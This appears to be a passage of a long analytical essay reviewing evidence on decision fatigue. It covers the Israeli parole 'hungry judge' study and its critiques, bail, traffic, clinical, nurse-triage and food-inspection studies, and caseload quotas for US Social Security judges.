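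In their reply, Danziger's team said that the decline remained after they controlled for representation, that the order didn't depend on the prison, and that too few lawyers had several clients for their choices to matter. Chatziathanasiou finds this unconvincing. The team knew which prison the cases came from for only five of the 50 days, and it didn't say whether controlling for representation had made the decline smaller. A decline half as steep might still have been statistically significant.

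Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also objected that Danziger's team counted postponed decisions as rejections. Postponements made up 48.4% of all the recorded rejections, so the 1,112 rulings included roughly 400 grants, 370 refusals and 345 postponements. The grant rate among cases the judges decided was about 52%, compared with the 36% reported in the paper.

A postponement keeps the prisoner in prison until the next hearing, about a month later, so counting it as a rejection makes sense when measuring the effect on him, but less sense when measuring the judge's mental state. *Long Road to Freedom* (Timor and Elisha, 2021), based on observations of Israeli parole hearings and interviews with board members, found that repeated postponements and late documents delay many releases. Even a rested judge can't rule on a file with a missing report. If prisoners without lawyers were more likely to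 have incomplete files, and also went last, postponements would become more common towards the end of a session even if judges didn't get tired.

### When the judge stops for lunch

Even if cases are heard in random order, the share of favorable rulings could decline before a break if judges avoid starting long cases then. Glöckner (2016) used a simulation in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* to estimate the size of this decline.

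His imaginary judge never gets tired or makes mistakes. She receives 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% deserve a favourable ruling. Favourable rulings take 7.37 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.21, as in the real data, and each session lasts up to an hour. She can tell roughly how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. If the case won't fit in the time left, she takes her break and hears it first in the next session.

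With fifteen minutes left, nearly every case fits. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. The favourable share of the cases she can still hear is therefore:

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

| Minutes left | Favourable cases that fit | Unfavourable cases that fit | Favourable share of cases that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
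| 15 | Nearly all | Nearly all | 36% |
| 8 | 62% | 92% | 28% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

The rows for eight and three minutes come from the same assumptions. This selective dropout also explains part of the recovery after a break. The long case that didn't fit becomes the first case of the next session, and it probably deserves a favourable ruling. In the simulation, the grant rate started at about 45% and fell steeply, much as the real rate did.

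The simulation overstates how well a case's length predicts its outcome. For the version in the table, Glöckner gave case lengths a standard deviation of two minutes, but the real figure was about five. He reports similar results with a more realistic, skewed distribution. Under that distribution, however, 38% of favourable cases and 55% of unfavourable ones would fit into the last five minutes. About 28% of the cases that fit would then be favourable, so the decline should be much shallower.

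A larger doubt is whether the judges could foresee anything about the next case. According to Danziger's team, a clerk gave the judge the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared. Glöckner therefore also simulated a judge who knew nothing about the next case and stopped once the hour had passed. The decline disappeared, because whether the judge heard a tenth case depended only on how long the first nine took.

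A smaller decline of about 15 percentage points reappeared when he added two features of the original study. Rulings resembled the ones just before them, and the study's famous graph left out the last 5% of cases in each session. The case that takes a judge past her time limit is more likely to be long, and therefore favourable, so leaving out the end of each session removes more grants than refusals.

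However, trimming can't fully explain the original result, because Daljord's team still found a steep decline when it analysed all 1,112 rulings. Glöckner lists other facts that his account doesn't explain well. The judges also began the day with about 65% favourable rulings, when no long case could have been carried over from an earlier session that morning. Glöckner estimates that time management could explain a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points, depending on how much the judges could foresee.

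If representation contributed its maximum of 20 points, the alternative explanations together would account for the whole 65-point drop for judges with good foresight, and for all but about 30 points for judges without any. This sum is crude, because the two processes overlap and the figures on lawyers come from Weinshall-Margel and Shapard's own data, but a large part of the original drop could still have occurred without any change in the judges.

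### An effect as large as the height gap between men and women

The psychologist Daniel Lakens thinks the result can be rejected on its size alone. Researchers often express effects as d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and they can convert a change in percentages using the odds ratio:

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π

A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to an odds ratio of about 35 and a d of 1.96, about the same as the height difference between Dutch men and women. Lakens argues that if hunger affected people this strongly, nobody would need a study to discover it, because it would disrupt society every day. Schools would stop teaching before lunch, and surgeons wouldn't operate then.

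This is a good reason to doubt that hunger or tiredness caused the whole drop, especially as a replication of depletion experiments in 23 laboratories found an effect size of only d = 0.04. It doesn't rule out that workload affected the judges, or establish whether the mistake comes from the order of the cases, the timing of the breaks or something else.

The comparison with height may also be too harsh. Here d measures the change in rulings relative to how much the cases differ from one another. If most prisoners who come before a board have similar claims to parole, a fairly small change in strictness could reverse many rulings and produce a large d. In the experiments on rare targets in visual search, people did shift their thresholds a lot, but they were responding to a different mix of cases, whereas the parole judges supposedly faced the same mix all day.

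### What a depleted judge should do next

If status quo depletion is correct and granting parole takes more mental effort than refusing it, a judge who has just granted several requests should be more depleted than one who has refused the same number, and so less likely to grant the next one. The original study was not designed to test this prediction.

Daljord and colleagues found the opposite. Each earlier grant in a session raised the odds of another by about 43%, although each extra case since the last break lowered them by about a third. Danziger's team had seen a similar effect of earlier grants and used it to argue that judges weren't filling a daily quota. It is evidence against a quota, but also against the team's own theory.

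This test may have a flaw. Suppose one judge grows strict quickly and another slowly, and neither considers earlier rulings. A model that assumes they tire at the same rate will underestimate the second judge's chance of granting the next request. That judge will also have granted more requests so far, so earlier grants will seem to encourage later ones even though they have no effect.

When Daljord's team let the pattern differ between judges, the average effect of earlier grants fell by about half but stayed positive. For two judges it was clearly positive, which contradicts the theory. Only one of the eight judges fitted all the theory's predictions, and the estimate for that judge was imprecise. Two judges showed no clear decline within sessions, although Danziger's team had reported that every judge was more generous at the start of a session than at the end. With so few rulings per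 judge, the results for individual judges are suggestive at best.

The test makes status quo depletion an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out tiredness in general. A judge might find every decision tiring, whether granting or denying parole, and rely more on first impressions as the session continued. Daljord and colleagues note that this looser theory could explain a rise in grants as easily as a fall, so it is hard to disprove with the data.

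Runs of grants could also have a simpler cause, the order of the cases. If the board heard one lawyer's clients or one prison's strongest candidates together, grants would cluster even if each ruling was independent of the last. Daljord's team found little connection between the cases' measured characteristics and their order, but it couldn't test for characteristics missing from the files.

### New rulings from the same setting

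In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) went back to the same setting and collected new data by hand from case files for 2005, 2006 and 2008. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study. The team started with 2,360 cases and analysed 804 rulings by nine judges.

The grant rate fell again, but from about 60% to around 30% instead of nearly to zero. In the main model, each later position lowered the chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.75 to 2.0). The board heard about 30 cases a day in three sessions, or around ten per session. The tenth prisoner in a session would therefore be about 12 points less likely to get parole than the first, though the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 18 points.

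A 12-point fall, say from 64% to 52%, corresponds to a d of less than 0.3, compared with about 0.7 for a fall from 60% to 30%. An effect that small is much easier to believe, so Lakens's objection has little force against it.

In the new data, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had said, prisoners later in a session were less likely to have a lawyer. The share with a lawyer was 17 percentage points higher among the first three cases than among the rest. Prisoners with a lawyer were 18 percentage points more likely to get parole than similar prisoners without one. Together, these figures imply that lawyers would account for a difference of only about 3 percentage points in the parole rate between early and late cases. The researchers also analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately, and the estimates pointed in the same direction for both groups. Adjusting for the prison or for each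 lawyer's number of cases made little difference.

Meier and colleagues tested Glöckner's explanation in several ways. The decline remained when they left out the last case or the final five minutes of every session. It shrank but didn't disappear when they dropped the first three cases or the last three. It also remained when they accounted for whether the previous ruling had been favourable and how many earlier rulings that day had been.

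They also looked for direct evidence that judges were saving long cases for after the break, in which case those at the end of a session should be shorter. The estimated change in length was 0.04 per position, presumably in minutes, with a standard error of 0.16. This estimate is too imprecise to rule this out. Over ten positions, it is compatible with cases becoming nearly three minutes shorter, which is more than the difference in length between average favourable and unfavourable rulings in the original study. The tests that left out the last cases are better evidence against Glöckner's account.

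Chance is an unlikely explanation for the decline. When the researchers shuffled the positions at random 500 times, the estimate from the real order was large compared with those from the shuffled orders. But shuffling can't show whether the original order was related to the strength of the cases, which is the harder problem.

### What could still be wrong with the new study

The researchers excluded about two-thirds of the cases they collected. The largest group was 779 cases that the board had postponed. Another 454 concerned prison conditions or earlier parole decisions, and in 91 the lawyer and the prosecution had agreed on the outcome beforehand. The researchers also dropped cases with missing or contradictory records, and 43 prisoners with sentences of more than eight years.

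Most of these exclusions are reasonable, and leaving out postponements answers one of the objections to the 2011 study. But it may create another kind of selective dropout, because postponements also became more common later in a session. If a judge who is short of time decides the easy refusals and puts off the promising cases, which take longer, the remaining rulings will become less favourable even if her standards haven't changed. Meier and colleagues reran their analysis with postponements counted as refusals, and the results stayed within the margin of error of the original ones. Prisoners heard late in a session were therefore probably less likely to leave the hearing with parole, but this doesn't establish that the judge thought less of their cases.

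The two papers also differ on who set the order. In 2011, Danziger's team said it depended on when lawyers arrived. In the 2025 paper, officials say the Prison Service set it at random, although late vans and lawyers sometimes changed it. Both could be partly true, for instance if the service drew up a list and the board then heard whoever was present. But only about 40% of the prisoners in the new data had a lawyer, so lawyers' arrival times can't have fixed the position of the rest. By "random", officials may mean only that the list followed no rule they knew of.

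If the order was random, early and late prisoners should have been alike. Of the twelve characteristics the researchers checked, only representation by a lawyer was clearly related to position. They also estimated that hidden differences would have to be more than three times as strong as all the measured differences combined to explain the decline. That estimate is useful only if the measured characteristics are a fair guide to the hidden ones. A lawyer's private knowledge of which client would make the best impression, for example, might have little to do with anything in the file.

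Outside researchers can't check the new data because the files are sensitive and Meier's team had to sign an agreement not to distribute them. Daljord's team did get access to the original 1,112 rulings.

### Why did late prisoners reoffend more?

Meier and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether early release makes prisoners more or less likely to return to prison, not whether judges get tired. They treated a prisoner's position in the queue as roughly random. If prisoners heard early and late are alike except that fewer of the late ones get parole, any difference in how often they return must come from the parole decision.

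Overall, 42% of the prisoners had returned to prison by 2013. After the researchers allowed for the measured differences between cases, each later position raised that chance by 0.89 percentage points. It also lowered the chance of parole by 1.38 points, so they estimate the effect of parole by dividing one figure by the other:

0.89 / 1.38 ≈ 0.64

For prisoners whose release depended on their place in the queue, getting parole would cut the chance of returning to prison by 64 percentage points. The researchers conclude that refusing parole does harm, perhaps because prisoners learn more about crime or lose touch with their families.

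That would be an extraordinarily large effect. In the same data, 36.7% of paroled prisoners returned to prison, compared with 49.9% of those who served their full sentence. Adjusting for prisoners' characteristics gives a gap of about 12 percentage points. Even this gap may overstate the benefit of parole, since boards try to release the prisoners who are least likely to reoffend. The researchers compare their estimate with studies of electronic monitoring as an alternative to prison, but the Argentinian study they cite, one of the more favourable, found a reduction of only 11 to 16 points.

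If parole lowers the chance of return by 12 points, a fall of 1.38 points in the grant rate should raise reoffending by about 0.17 points per position. That is less than a fifth of the observed rise. Chance could explain the rest, but only just, because the confidence interval for the rise runs from about 0.2 to 1.6 points. Prisoners whose cases were close calls may also have benefited unusually strongly from release, as the researchers believe.

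Alternatively, the prisoners heard late in the order may have been worse risks in ways that the files didn't record. They would then have reoffended more often even if the board had treated everyone alike, and the judges may have refused them more often because of something they saw at the hearing. The reoffending figures therefore weaken the claim that the order was as good as random, although Meier and colleagues present them as a consequence of the order.

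### Fewer grants, but not necessarily worse decisions

Prisoners in these hearings were probably less likely to get parole if their cases came late in a session. Two sets of rulings show this pattern, and neither lawyers nor the timing of breaks seems to explain all of the decline in the second set. The best available estimate is a fall of around 12 percentage points over ten cases, and weaker late cases may explain part of it. The drop from 65% to nearly zero is not a credible measure of how tiredness or hunger affects judges. There is no good evidence that food restores a judge's leniency, since neither study varied what the judges ate or compared meals with other kinds of rest.

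Suppose the whole 12-point fall did come from a change in the judges. Their decisions could still have become worse, stayed about as good or even improved. Imagine 100 prisoners, of whom 60 are suitable for release:

| Judge | Suitable prisoners released | Unsuitable prisoners released | Total released | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 48 | 12 | 60 | 76 |
| Late, stricter | 41 | 7 | 48 | 74 |
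| Late, worse at telling them apart | 33 | 15 | 48 | 58 |
| Late, better at telling them apart | 45 | 3 | 48 | 82 |

The grant rate is the same in all three late rows. The stricter judge makes almost as many correct decisions as before, but she keeps seven more suitable prisoners in prison and releases five fewer unsuitable ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The judge who has become worse at telling suitable prisoners from unsuitable ones makes 18 more mistakes than she did early in the session.

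The new data weakly suggest that judges became stricter. The decline was steeper for prisoners with more previous sentences, longer terms and worse behaviour in prison, whom a stricter judge might start to refuse. But a judge who paid less attention and relied on the prisoner's record might also refuse them.

Reoffending records can't easily distinguish between these possibilities, because staying in prison may change how a prisoner behaves afterwards. A parole board could learn more by randomizing the order of its cases each morning and fixing its breaks in advance. A second panel could then decide a sample of the same cases from recordings, with plenty of time and without knowing when the first panel had heard them. If the first panel's late rulings differed from the second panel's more often than its early ones did, with some stricter and some more lenient, the judges would probably have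 become less accurate as well as stricter.

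## Decision fatigue in other courts, clinics and inspections

If making decisions wore down the Israeli parole judges, it should also wear down other people who decide one case after another. Psychologists call this hypothesis *decision fatigue*. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, define it as a tendency towards less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones builds up. If the hypothesis is right, reviewers should drift towards the easy option during a session and drift back after a break.

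It isn't always obvious which option is easier. A tired doctor might order fewer tests to save effort, or more tests to avoid working out who needs them. Unless researchers say in advance how fatigue should change decisions, they can interpret almost any trend as evidence of it.

### Depletion in the laboratory

Danziger's team explained the parole rulings with depletion theory, which comes from experiments with two tasks. Only some participants have to exert self-control in the first task, as Englert and Bertrams (2021) explain in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*. For example, they might have to name the ink colour when the word "red" appears in blue, while the others see words that match their colours. Everyone then does another task that needs self-control. If self-control draws on a limited resource, the people who had the harder first task should do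 worse on the second.

In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) report that their earlier analysis of published experiments found an average depletion effect of 0.62 standard deviations. At that size, the average depleted person would do worse than about 73% of rested people. But journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, which inflates such averages. According to *Cognitive Reserve?*, a review of theories of mental capacity, the effect disappeared and even changed sign when Carter and McCullough corrected for this bias.

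Hagger and Chatzisarantis then led the 2016 replication in 23 laboratories, with 2,141 participants and methods fixed in advance. The effect was 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15), so the average depleted person did worse than about 52% of rested people. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues later ran another study across many laboratories and also found little sign of depletion. Englert and Bertrams argue that their study provided no evidence either way. A null result is weak evidence against depletion if the first task failed to tire anyone.

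These experiments make it unlikely that using up a mental resource causes large changes in reviewers' decisions. They provide much less evidence about whether four hours of hearings affect a judge, since people can get tired or bored without using up such a resource. Field studies are needed to answer that question.

### Bail decisions before and after lunch

The largest test of decision fatigue in courts looked at arraignments, the hearings where American judges decide whether newly arrested people go free until their next court date. Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022), in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, analysed 96,318 decisions by 41 judges in one large city. The judges released 58% of defendants unconditionally and set bail for 40%. About 7% of the defendants with bail could pay it at the hearing, so setting bail usually meant sending someone to jail.

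The day shift ran from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. with lunch at 1 p.m., and the evening shift from 5 p.m. to 1 a.m. with dinner at 9:15 p.m. Judges rarely took other breaks. They generally knew nothing about a case until it came up, so they couldn't postpone long cases until after lunch, as Glöckner suggested the parole judges might have done.

Defendants appeared roughly in the order of their arrest, and police arrest different people for different things at different hours. Release rates fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 a.m., but much of that drop came from changes in the cases. Shroff and Vamvourellis adjusted for the charge, the judge, the courtroom, the type of lawyer, and the defendant's age, sex, race, housing, convictions and missed court dates. They built one model of when a case with given characteristics would come up and another of whether the judge would release the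 defendant. Their method gives the right answer if either model is correct, as long as the data include every characteristic that matters.

After this adjustment, the release rate fell by about 6 points between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m., and by about 6 points between 6 p.m. and 9:15 p.m. It stayed flat in the sessions after lunch and after dinner.

If tiredness caused the fall before lunch, a 75-minute break should have reversed at least some of it. The release rate was only 0.5 percentage points higher in the half hour after lunch than in the half hour before (95% confidence interval −2 to 3), so a full recovery of 6 points is very unlikely. This comparison is more convincing than the trend over the morning because the cases just before and just after lunch had similar recorded characteristics. The release rate didn't change significantly after dinner either, but judges sometimes worked through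 that break.

Decision fatigue predicted the decline in two of the four sessions, but not the flat rates in the other two or the lack of recovery. Judges may have become slightly stricter over the first few hours of a shift and stayed that way. Unrecorded differences between early and late defendants could also produce this pattern.

Shroff and Vamvourellis also considered that the easy option might be to do what the prosecutor asks. In 39,157 cases with a recorded request, judges nearly always agreed to release, but they set bail only 57% of the time when prosecutors wanted it. Agreement therefore had plenty of room to rise as judges tired, but it barely changed within sessions. It fell by 2.7 percentage points across the lunch break, as depletion theory predicts, but chance could easily explain so small a change.

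The judge assigned to a defendant mattered more than the time of day. Among cases with identical recorded characteristics, release rates varied between judges with a standard deviation of almost 10 percentage points.

### Traffic court

*The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (Hemrajani and Hobert, 2024) found a larger decline in the traffic courts of Pulaski County, Arkansas. At arraignments there, which take about a minute each, drivers enter a plea and the judge can dismiss charges immediately. Other things equal, the share of charges dismissed fell from around 30% at the start of a session to under 18% at the end.

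The unadjusted hourly rates look much like the famous parole graph. Judges dismissed about 20% of charges early in the morning and 14% later in the morning, then 28% just after lunch and 13% later in the afternoon. Fatigue could explain both declines and the jump after lunch, but not why judges dismissed more charges just after lunch than when they first arrived. This suggests that the afternoon cases differed from the morning ones.

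Hemrajani and Hobert had much less information about their cases than Shroff and Vamvourellis. They controlled for the type of offence, the number of charges, the plea, the judge and whether the driver had a lawyer. They did not have the drivers' records, although their interviews indicated that a clean record could persuade a judge to drop a minor charge. Court staff told them that neither the number of charges nor their severity affected the order of cases. But clerks called cases in the order they had processed them, and drivers who submitted their paperwork early may have had better records or better excuses.

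The researchers also expected tired judges to impose higher fines, since people who don't contest a ticket pay the maximum. But fines didn't rise, and dismissals at trials, which take an hour or two each, didn't fall. Judges may resist fatigue better when they have time to weigh the evidence, but only 1,793 of the 16,513 charges that came to court reached a trial, so a modest decline would have been hard to detect.

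The arraignment study deserves more weight because it covers more cases, adjusts for far more of what judges know about a defendant, and directly tests the effect of a break.

### Antibiotics, sick leave and the time of day

Much of the research on decision fatigue comes from medicine. In 2014 Jeffrey Linder and colleagues reported that primary care doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on. In *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026) describe the usual explanation, which is that writing a prescription satisfies the patient and keeps the visit short.

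Australian data partly fit this pattern. Maier, Powell and colleagues predicted in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (2024) that doctors would prescribe more antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) as the day went on. They found the expected rise for antibiotics, but no convincing change for opioids or benzodiazepines. Doctors also prescribed fewer statins and osteoporosis drugs late in the day.

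Gutman and colleagues looked for similar trends in about two million visits to Israeli military clinics:

| Hour starting | Antibiotics, for respiratory infections | Sick leave | Exemption from duties | Emergency referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | 9.7% | 12.4% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| Noon | 9.6% | 10.9% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 p.m. | 8.3% | 10.6% | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| 4 p.m. | 8.8% | 8.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% |

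Antibiotic prescriptions didn't rise, and sick leave became less common. The researchers attribute the drop in sick leave to decision fatigue, arguing that refusing it takes less effort and suits the army. But granting sick leave satisfies the patient and ends the visit quickly, and antibiotics are usually called the easy option for the same reasons. Decision fatigue could therefore have explained a rise in sick leave as well.

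The mix of patients probably changed over the day as well. A soldier who wakes up with a fever will go to the clinic in the morning, while one who comes at four has often been well enough to work most of the day. Gutman and colleagues adjusted for each doctor's usual habits but not for how ill the patients were. With two million visits, even a small change in the mix of patients would produce a statistically significant trend.

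Some studies use "decision fatigue" to mean the effects of having too many patients. *'Decision fatigue' in hospitalists*, from Today's Hospitalist, reports a study that linked unusually high patient numbers to problems such as giving patients drugs they shouldn't have been given. Hospital doctors with more patients have less time for each, so they could make these mistakes without being tired. Reviews of the subject combine very different kinds of evidence. The 23 articles in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* range from interviews with 14 nurses to an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts.

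### Nurses at the end and the start of a shift

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that avoids most of these problems. The researchers studied nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs care on a scale from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). The journal accepted their plan before they had access to the data, so they couldn't choose the comparisons or the predicted direction of the effect afterwards.

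They derived their predictions from an economic theory in which thinking is costly and tiredness makes it costlier. A tired nurse therefore gathers less information about each caller and relies more on her habits. In the theory, the probability that she chooses rating i is:

P(i) = pᵢ exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(vⱼ/λ)

Here pᵢ is how often she chooses that rating overall, vᵢ is how good it would be for this caller, and λ (lambda) is how much effort it takes her to take in information. Suppose she tells 60% of callers with a certain complaint to wait and 40% to seek care urgently, and for one caller urgent care is better by two units. With λ at 1, she gives the right advice 83% of the time. If tiredness doubles λ and her overall rates stay the same, her accuracy for this caller drops to 64%.

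Andersson and colleagues therefore predicted that tired nurses would more often choose their own most common rating for a given type of call. They also predicted higher urgency ratings, because sending a caller to a doctor is the safe choice when a nurse hasn't ruled out something serious.

The share of calls that nurses gave the highest urgency rating rose from 14.8% at around 8 a.m. to 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. This rise may not reflect fatigue, because ordinary clinics close in the evening and people who phone at midnight may be sicker than those who phone in the morning.

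To separate the effect of nurses' fatigue from that of sicker callers, the researchers compared nurses answering calls at the same time in the afternoon. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for about 35 minutes and taken four. The phone system assigned callers to nurses more or less at random, so both groups dealt with similar patients. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after breaks of 8 to 40 minutes, using only busy stretches with at least five calls on each side of the break.

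The full dataset had 231,076 calls to 174 nurses, but the main tests used far fewer. The comparison of urgency ratings between shifts used 9,648 calls, and the one around breaks used 3,794.

Nurses near the end of their shift gave ratings 0.05 standard deviations higher than nurses who had just started (95% interval −0.002 to 0.10). Their odds of choosing their usual rating were 7% higher, but the true difference could be anywhere from 6% lower to 20% higher. Around breaks, both estimates were in the opposite direction to the prediction.

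Andersson and colleagues report that the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. This overstates the evidence. The ratio depends on how large an effect the fatigue hypothesis predicts, and their calculation assumed effects with a standard deviation of 10 points on a scale that runs only from 0 to 4. Any realistic effect is close to zero by comparison. With a standard deviation of about 0.28 points, the difference they designed the study to detect, the observed difference in urgency between shifts would be about 1.4 times more likely under the fatigue hypothesis than under no effect, which is hardly evidence either way.

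The intervals are more informative than the ratio. They rule out a large effect of six hours' work on either measure, but not a small one. The study also can't show whether tired nurses made more mistakes, because the average urgency would stay the same if they overrated some callers and underrated others.

An earlier study of similar work reached the opposite conclusion. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) analysed about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish helpline and found that nurses made more cautious referrals the longer they had worked since their last break. The two services may differ, but the Swedish study was better protected against chance findings because its researchers had to commit to their analysis in advance.

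### Food inspectors who find less

None of these studies directly measures mistakes, but *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, by Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel (2020), comes closer. It analysed thousands of inspections of restaurants and other food businesses, and found that food-safety inspectors cited fewer violations the more of the day they had already spent inspecting.

According to the paper's *Online Supplement*, each hour an inspector had already spent on inspections reduced the number of violations cited by 3.7%. The standard error implies a plausible range of about 1.6% to 5.8%. Inspections lasted about an hour on average, and inspectors cited an average of 2.4 violations in each. After two hours of earlier inspections, an inspector would cite about 7% fewer violations, or one fewer in every five or six inspections.

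Ibanez and Toffel compared visits by the same inspector to the same restaurant, because simply comparing early and late inspections could mislead. Strict inspectors might start late, or dirty restaurants might get morning visits. If an inspector found four violations at a café when it was her first stop of the day and three when it was her third, neither her usual strictness nor the café's usual cleanliness could explain the difference. They also adjusted for the month, the year, the type of inspection, the broad time of day and how many times anyone had inspected the restaurant before.

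Inspectors might still have visited a restaurant first on days when they expected it to be dirty. In an earlier version of the paper, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), Ibanez and Toffel checked whether restaurants with more violations on their previous visit came earlier in the day. If anything, these restaurants came very slightly later, which would hide a decline rather than create one. Inspectors also told Ibanez and Toffel that hygiene often gets worse during the day as a kitchen serves more customers.

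Violation counts come closer to measuring accuracy than grant rates do, because whether a restaurant's fridge is too warm is a fact that doesn't depend on what the inspector has done that morning. Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors overlook violations but don't invent them, so fewer citations for the same conditions mean more missed violations, or lower sensitivity in signal detection terms.

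The inspectors may have become worse at recognising violations, or they may have raised their threshold for recording them. For example, an inspector might notice an unlabelled container and decide that it isn't worth the paperwork. The decline was somewhat steeper for minor violations (4.3% an hour) than for the critical ones that more directly cause illness (2.9%). That would fit a rising threshold, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two rates differ.

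Some of the decline came from haste. Inspections got about 3% shorter with each hour the inspector had already spent inspecting, although inspectors also found slightly fewer violations per hour. When a visit was likely to run past an inspector's usual finishing time, she cited 5% fewer violations and finished about 4% sooner, with no clear change in violations found per hour. Ibanez and Toffel attribute this to inspectors wanting to go home rather than to fatigue.

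Inspectors also cited about 1.7% more violations for each violation they had found at the previous restaurant. A manager who saw an inspector's citations fall over a day might therefore blame fatigue when the inspector had visited several clean kitchens in a row.

### The likely size of the effect, and the case for breaks

Converting the results to standard deviations allows a rough comparison. For the court decisions, the conversion uses the odds ratio, as in Lakens's critique of the parole study:

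| Reviewers | Comparison | Change towards the supposed easy option, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas traffic judges | Start and end of a session | 0.37 |
| Israeli parole judges, newer data | First and tenth case | 0.27 |
| Arraignment judges | 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. | 0.14 |
| Food inspectors | No earlier inspections and two hours of them | 0.07 |
| Swedish nurses | Start of a shift and six hours later | 0.05 |

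The two largest estimates come from studies that relied heavily on officials' assurances about the order of cases. The other three studies were better able to separate the effect of fatigue from differences between cases, and they found effects below 0.15 standard deviations. The jobs differ too much for a fair comparison of methods, but it is most reasonable to expect a small effect during a normal working day, perhaps 0.05 to 0.15 standard deviations, and in some jobs none.

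A small effect can matter in a large system. In the arraignment court, a fall of 6 percentage points would mean that 6 more defendants in every 100 had to post bail or go to jail because of the time of their hearing.

The evidence that breaks restore accuracy is weaker still. Arraignment judges' decisions didn't change after lunch, and the Swedish nurses' decisions didn't change after shorter breaks. Ibanez and Toffel found no significant effect of breaks between inspections, but few of their inspectors took long ones. English mammogram readers recalled more women again after a break, though this was probably a change in threshold rather than accuracy. The best evidence in favour comes from *Cognitive Function and Human Capital Accumulation Across the Day*, which found that students at a college that assigned timetables at random performed 0.05 standard deviations worse in back-to-back classes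 than after a break.

These results don't justify abolishing breaks. The people in the court and nursing studies had scheduled breaks, so their records can't show what would happen if they worked eight hours without stopping. Breaks also matter for reviewers' health and comfort, even if they don't improve accuracy. British workers are entitled to a break of at least 20 minutes when they work more than six hours, yet *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out-of-Hours Primary Care* cites a survey in which 77% of general practitioners took no breaks during clinic sessions. Mandatory breaks would help people who feel unable to stop while patients are waiting.

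A manager who introduces breaks should also reduce the quota. If a reviewer decides 120 cases in eight hours, two new 15-minute breaks would cut her time per case from four minutes to three minutes and 45 seconds. The evidence that reviewers make more mistakes with less time per case is stronger than the evidence that short breaks prevent mistakes.

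## Caseloads, quotas and backlogs in benefits and asylum decisions

Agencies that decide benefits or asylum claims often have thousands of people waiting, and a backlog can put pressure on their reviewers for years. Managers usually respond by raising targets, hiring quickly and simplifying procedures at the same time. This makes it hard to tell whether heavy caseloads lead to worse decisions, and some of the most striking figures have other explanations.

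### How a Social Security judge decides a claim

Americans who are too ill or injured to work can claim disability benefits from the Social Security Administration. State officials make the initial decision. People they refuse can eventually ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the agency but decides cases independently. About a third of refused claimants request a hearing, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Action Against Social Security Judges Threatens Fair Access to Benefits*, and roughly a quarter of all approvals come at this stage.

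The judge asks a fixed series of questions, starting with whether the claimant earns too much to qualify. The next questions are whether the condition is severe and whether it is on an official list of conditions that qualify automatically. If it isn't on the list, the judge asks whether the claimant could still do a previous job or any other job. No lawyer argues the agency's side, so the judge has to look for evidence both for and against the claim. Many files run to more than 500 pages, according to a lawsuit by the judges' union described in Legal News (2013).

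In 2007 the Social Security Administration told its judges that it expected each of them to complete 500 to 700 dispositions (decisions and dismissals) a year. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021) reports that the agency based this range on past trends and the views of some regional managers, and kept no record of how it chose the numbers. A judge who works 220 eight-hour days a year would have about 2.5 to 3.5 hours for each case.

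The average Social Security judge decided nearly 540 cases in 2013, according to *Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* (Gelbach, 2018). Output has since fallen to about 357 dispositions per judge, based on the 1,194 judges and 426,563 dispositions that Chronicle Legal's *Social Security Hearing System Dashboard* lists for the twelve months to July 2026. That works out at just under five hours per disposition. Judges approved 57.6% of claims.

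### The judge who allowed almost everything

David Daugherty, a Social Security judge in Huntington, West Virginia, decided 1,284 cases in fiscal year 2010 and awarded benefits in all but four. He would have had less than an hour and a half for each case. These figures alone do not show that he was too busy to find reasons to refuse claims.

But Daugherty was taking bribes from a disability lawyer, Eric Conn. He pleaded guilty in 2017 to accepting illegal payments and admitted receiving more than $609,000 from Conn. He had assigned himself Conn's cases, told Conn what kind of medical evidence to supply, and approved some claims without a hearing. His output was high partly because he had decided in advance to approve Conn's claims.

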